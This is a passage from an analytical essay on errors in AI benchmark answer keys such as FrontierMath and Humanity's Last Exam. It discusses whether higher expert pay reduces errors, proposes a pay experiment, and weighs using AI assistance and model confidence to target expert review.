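FrontierMath did even worse, although expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, an unsigned reference site, another mathematician reviewed each problem blind, and a second review of 35 problems found two with wrong answers and six with missing assumptions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) then disclosed errors in 42% of the problems, not all of them wrong final answers. After the corrections, scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of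 problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts.

The corrections allow a crude test of pay within one benchmark. Epoch's $7,500 prize for a problem in Tier 4, the hardest of the original levels, was much larger than its earlier fees per question. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the number of problems that Epoch corrected or removed:

| Level | Problems before the update | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
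|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

With only 50 problems, a difference this size could easily be due to chance. Tier 4 problems are also harder, so they might have contained more errors if writers had been paid the lower rate, and the prize gave writers a reason to prefer problems that models failed. The comparison doesn't clearly show that higher pay reduced errors, but it can't rule out an effect.

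Comparing error rates across benchmarks would be even less informative, because auditors searched some benchmarks more thoroughly than others and counted different things as errors. Humanity's Last Exam is also not an example of the cheap alternative, given Scale AI's involvement.

None of these audits varies pay while keeping the task the same, which is needed to test the claim about being outbid. An evaluator could do this for answer-key checking by advertising the same job at $60 an hour to some specialists and $120 to others, then paying everyone $120 so that any difference came from who applied and not from how hard they worked. Each reviewer would check a set of answers with planted errors. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors found would take about 350 planted errors per group, or 18 reviewers per group with 20 errors each. Paying all 36 reviewers for ten hours each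 would cost $43,200. The study would actually need somewhat more reviewers, and so cost more, because some reviewers are better than others and each reviewer's results on different errors are not independent.

### AI help for less experienced reviewers

AI assistance could narrow the gap between reviewers, or it could make them all repeat the AI's mistakes. In a small related test, Hwang and colleagues showed their experts passages whose relevance they and the AI judge had assessed differently, along with the AI's reasons. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the AI's, or accept the AI's answer as a reasonable difference of opinion.

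They insisted on their own answer in only 15–17% of cases, whether or not they had written the question. But they switched to the AI's answer more often on the existing questions than on their own, where they tended to call the disagreement subjective. People who know a topic less well may therefore defer to the AI more. Deferring improved their judgments if the AI was right, but the study had no independent answer key to measure how often it was.

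Deference to an AI model matters more when that model is being tested. If a junior reviewer accepts the model's confident explanation of why its laboratory plan would work, the evaluator reports the model's assessment of its own work as an expert's finding. Using a different company's model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because different models can make the same mistakes.

AI looks more promising for deciding what a specialist should check. Zhai and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was strongly associated with errors in the exam. On the questions they changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between confidence and recorded accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections. Before then, the model was often confident in answers that the key marked as wrong.

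An evaluator could use this to save specialist hours. Suppose 50 of the 500 answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, and several models confidently contradict the key on 80 questions, including 40 of those 50. A specialist who checked those 80 would find 40 errors, while one who checked 80 questions at random would expect to find eight. Even a much weaker signal would save time.

This method is biased towards corrections that raise scores, because it finds wrong answer keys that lower the models' scores but misses those that match the models' mistakes. Zhai and colleagues also used models to propose and check some of their repairs, which could have shifted a few answers towards those that models tend to give. An evaluator can limit the bias by having the specialist also check some questions on which the models' answers match the key, without telling her which ones they are.
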